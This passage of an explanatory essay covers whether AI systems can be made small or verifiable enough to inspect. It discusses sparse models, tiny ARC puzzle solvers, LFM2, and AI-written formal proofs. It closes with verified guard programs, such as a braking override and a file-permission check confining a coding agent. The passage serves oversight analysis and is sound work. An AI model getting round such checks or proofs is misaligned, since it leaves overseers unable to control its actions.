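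More capable models would probably have far too many concepts to review, even if each one had its own neuron and a clear label. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) mentions a report of up to 34 million interpretable features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from 2024. Reading that many labels nonstop at one per second would take 13 months, not counting the time needed to study how the features interact.

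Gao and colleagues don't expect their method ever to produce the most capable models. One of their proposals is to train a sparse model alongside a dense one on a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception, with learned translations between the two. In an early test, they changed one feature in the sparse model and translated the change into the dense model, which then became much more likely to close a quotation with the wrong mark. This approach could make parts of a large model easier to study, but it gives an after-the-fact explanation of the kind Rudin criticised, and the explanation can be no more accurate than the translation.

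### Small networks that solve puzzles

The minimum size set by stored facts hardly matters for a task that needs little knowledge, such as the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), by Guan Wang and colleagues, describes a network with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples. Its two parts, inspired by the brain, update at different speeds. Its reported score on ARC-AGI-1 was 41%, and it also solved Sudoku puzzles and mazes.

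ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the network on hidden puzzles. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* (2025) reports a score of 32%, and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize's team then changed parts of the system to see which ones affected performance. An ordinary transformer of similar size did almost as well as the brain-inspired design. Much of the performance came from an outer loop that the original paper had said little about, which feeds the network's answer back in for further improvement. Training on other puzzles helped only a little, and most of the score came from memorising solutions to the evaluation's own tasks.

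For both the 19-neuron steering network and the puzzle-solving model, the developers credited a design inspired by biology, but later tests showed that much of the benefit came from a simpler feature. That feature was sparse wiring in the steering network and repeated refinement in the puzzle-solving model.

Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, dropped the two-part design and kept the refinement. The Tiny Recursive Model is a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the model starts with the puzzle, a first answer and a set of working numbers. It updates the working numbers several times, uses them to revise the answer, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2. These scores were higher than those of several language models of the time, including DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the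 model has less than 0.01% of their parameters. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that an even smaller system, CompressARC, reached 20–34% on ARC-AGI-1 with 76,000 parameters.

Networks can be thousands of times smaller than language models and still do well on some reasoning problems. But these networks are trained on the particular kind of puzzle they will face, whereas a language model uses the same parameters for a grid puzzle, a contract and a computer program. If most of the small networks' score comes from memorising particular tasks, a new set of tasks would require retraining, and an inspector would have to start again with the new parameters.

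These networks are also harder to inspect than their size suggests. Reading seven million parameters would take 81 days, and the working numbers have no given meaning. The same parameters also act on different working numbers in every round, which makes the computation harder to follow. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that systems with few parameters can still do a lot of computation, partly because they often solve many altered copies of each puzzle and take a vote. The 19-neuron steering controller has the same problem on a smaller scale.

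### Liquid networks for language

Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Rus, who developed the 19-neuron steering network, later founded Liquid AI, which builds language models. Some hoped that its first models, announced in September 2024, would be readable too. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) describes them as liquid neural networks that are generally much smaller than ordinary language models, with a simpler structure that should make them easier to understand.

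The models that followed have little in common with the steering network. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), they consist mostly of short convolutions, which combine each token with a few of its neighbours, plus some of the attention layers found in ordinary transformers. Input-dependent gates control how much of each signal passes through. These gates loosely resemble the liquid neuron, whose speed depends on its input, but the layers contain no liquid time-constant equation or worm-inspired wiring. The developers chose this design through an automated search on real hardware for the best balance of quality, speed and memory use.

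The argument that people could inspect the steering network relied on its having 19 neurons. The smallest LFM2 model has about 74,000 in its feedforward layers alone, going by its published dimensions. The table compares its reading time with those of the other systems:

| System | Parameters | Time to read at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| Steering controller (Farsang and colleagues) | 1,833 | 31 minutes |
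| CompressARC | 76,000 | 21 hours |
| Tiny Recursive Model | 7 million | 81 days |
| Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 27 million | 10 months |
| Smallest LFM2 model | 350 million | 11 years |
| Largest LFM2 model | 8.3 billion | 263 years |

LFM2 models are small for language models and may be very useful on a phone or in a car. But they lack whatever made the steering network readable, so the hope expressed in 2024 would need new evidence. An inspector would have to use the same after-the-fact methods as for any other language model.

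### Having a large model write a small program

A large model can write a program to run the machine instead of running it directly, and people or proof tools can check that program before anyone uses it. Nobody then needs to understand how the large model works, as long as the check is good enough to catch mistakes in the program.

A language model can write a controller by searching for one. The model proposes a control program, a simulator runs it in closed loop, and the model revises the program based on its score and failures. After many rounds, engineers keep the best version that is short enough to read. This is similar to extracting a decision tree from a trained network, but a program can also contain formulas and memory. The car-following formula that scored 77 on a traffic benchmark fits on one readable line.

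A better search can find a better program of a given size, but it can't reduce C(k), the performance lost to the size limit. If no short program drives well in traffic, even a very capable language model won't find one.

Another route starts from a trained network and converts it into code. In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained small recurrent networks on simple algorithmic tasks. Their method first turns a network's internal state into a few whole numbers or bits, so that the network becomes a machine with a limited number of states. It then searches for short formulas that reproduce the network's steps. For instance, a network that adds two binary numbers digit by digit only has to store whether to carry a 1. Once the method has isolated that bit, it can express the network as a few lines of Python.

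The conversion method solved 32 of 62 tasks. GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, solved 30 by writing code directly, but missed 13 that the conversion method solved. Language models have improved greatly since then, so the comparison is mostly of historical interest. The conversion also works only if the network has learned something with a short exact description, such as addition. There is no reason to expect that recognising a pedestrian has such a description.

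### Proofs too long for people to read

Until recently, proving things about ordinary software took so much work that it was realistic only for small programs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, give the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code. Experts needed years of work to produce a computer-checked proof that it does exactly what its specification says for every input.

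AI has quickly made it feasible to verify much more software. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the language model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries, in work with the formal-methods company Theorem. The libraries already had test programs that run them on huge numbers of random inputs and check for crashes. Claude proved that these programs can't crash on any input under 64 megabytes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. Claude also found bugs that years of testing had missed.

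The proofs described in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take almost six years to read at one line per second, but nobody has to read them because a proof checker examines every step. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) makes the same point about the verification of xv6, a small operating system used in teaching. The project's AI agents needed about 1.6 million lines of proof for 6,657 lines of code, or 240 for each line, and the whole project took 102 days.

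Proving properties of a program makes its size much less important. People who rely on such a proof have to read the statement it proves and its assumptions, which can be short even when the program is long. The same holds for neural networks that a verifier can handle, but ordinary code has the advantage that its parts have names and intended purposes.

The difficulty then becomes stating correctly what is to be proved. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, warn that a valid proof can be worthless. In one of their examples, an AI system translated into formal language the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. (The right answer is 45.) The translation declared x to be a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so the condition can never hold and the false claim becomes provable. They also cite tests in which leading language models wrote formal descriptions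 of real software. Nearly all the descriptions were grammatically correct, but they scored only about 46% for matching what the code did.

A person therefore has to check the statement, which people find hard. Participants in Siu and colleagues' study, for example, were too willing to approve formal specifications. Trained readers with better tools would presumably do better, but making proofs easy to produce only changes what people have to inspect and doesn't remove the need for inspection.

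Errors can also occur in the software and assumptions that a proof relies on. The xv6 result holds only if the proof checker and the team's model of the processor and memory are correct. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a memory error found by random testing of a verified compression program. The error was in the software that runs programs written in Lean, the proof language, not in the verified code.

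### Work that nobody can specify in advance

The main objection to this approach is that it needs a statement to prove, and nobody can write one for most of what general AI systems do. "Doesn't crash" is an unusually convenient property because it means the same thing for every program. Other faults depend on the program's purpose. For example, an online shop may run smoothly while charging the wrong customer. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that the rules for how software should work are often only implicit, and that automated tools rarely detect violations of them.

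Developers often leave even the rules of a shop unwritten, and good medical advice or a fair summary is much harder to define formally. People turned to neural networks partly because they couldn't write down rules for such tasks. A short program that replaced a general system would have to contain those rules, so the lack of written rules is a problem for small readable programs as well as for proofs.

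Some software has a usable specification. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for a common compression format follows the published standard. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes proofs about parts of a compression library. AI agents wrote the proofs over 1,595 sessions, while people kept the final say over what the code was supposed to do. That division of labour works when a component is narrow enough for people to agree on what it should do.

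Safety-critical parts are often that narrow, even inside a system whose overall work is open-ended. Suppose a large network drives a car, and a small program checks its speed against the clear distance ahead:

v × t + v² / (2b) ≤ d.

Here v is the speed, t the time before the brakes take effect, b the braking deceleration and d the clear distance. At 15 metres per second, with t = 0.5 seconds and b = 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 7.5 + 18.75 = 26.25 metres to stop. If only 25 metres are clear, the program overrides the network and brakes. Anyone can read this rule, and an engineer can prove that a car always following it will stop before reaching a stationary obstacle, whatever the network does.

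The proof assumes that the brakes work and that d, the clear distance, is right. But d comes from a perception system, which may be large and unreadable, and a pedestrian it misses doesn't shorten d. The rule also doesn't cover a car that pulls out from the side, and it doesn't make the network a good driver. A verifier would have to consider many steps at once to cover moving traffic, as the near-collisions found in ACAS Xu showed.

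The same arrangement could work for a coding agent. People would verify the program that decides which files the agent may change, by proving that nothing outside a given folder changes without a person's approval. This guarantee is useful and doesn't depend on the size of the agent's network. But it doesn't limit what the agent writes inside the folder, so anyone who later runs that code elsewhere needs a separate reason to trust it.
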